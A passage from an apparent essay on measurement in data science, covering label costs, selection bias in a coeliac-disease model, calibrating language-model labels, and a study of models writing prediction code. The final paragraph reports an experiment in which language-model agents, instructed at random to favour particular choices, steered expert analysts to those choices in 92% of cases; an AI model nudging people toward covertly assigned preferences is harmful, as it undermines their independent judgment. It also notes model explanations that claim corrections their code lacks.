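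| Panel for one offended group: 1,000 comments, 100 answers each, 15 seconds per answer | 417 hours |

A team that cannot collect any labels can still do the first two. It can also list what else affects its target variable. Such a list would have raised doubts about using health-care costs to measure need. Keeping individual answers and dated versions takes almost no extra work.

Thinking about where the data came from also takes little effort, and sometimes it saves a whole project's worth of work. Another interviewee was building a model to find patients with coeliac disease, and it predicted test results well. But doctors had ordered the test only for patients who already seemed ill, and the clinic wanted to use the model on everyone. The interviewee noticed this and stopped the project. A method from biostatistics might have solved the problem, but the interviewee learned of it only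 afterwards.

Language models make some of the expensive steps cheaper, but they are a poor replacement for the reference labels. In *Measurement in the Age of AI* (2026), Dell and Rambachan recommend correcting a model's labels with a smaller sample measured by an explicit and credible standard, even when several models agree. The data scientist who estimated reading ability from an early lesson did much the same by checking the estimates against the few available test scores, so the top-down and improvised approaches are sometimes similar.

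No published study seems to have tested whether a measurement-led design gives better results than ordinary practice. The existing evidence concerns single steps, such as adding guidelines or replacing a target variable. Researchers could test the whole approach by giving several teams the same data and the same decision, asking half of them to follow a measurement-led design, and comparing the results on an outcome that none of the teams had seen.

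Zhang and Coston ran a related experiment with language models instead of human teams. They asked 11 models to write prediction code for child welfare, healthcare and employment, where past interventions had affected the recorded outcomes. Without guidance, the five newest models tried to predict the right quantity in 23% of child-welfare responses, 2% of healthcare responses and 78% of employment responses. When the prompt specified the target, the necessary assumption and the procedure, the success rate across the models was 99–100%. In 57% of the newest models' unguided child-welfare responses, the explanation mentioned the effect of past decisions but the code did not correct for it.

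The researchers assessed only the code and the explanations, so nobody knows whether the guidance would have led to better decisions about children or patients. But people may not catch such mistakes by themselves. Zhang and Coston cite an experiment in which expert analysts worked with language model agents that were instructed at random to favour particular choices. In 92% of cases, the analysts picked the outcome measure their agent favoured.
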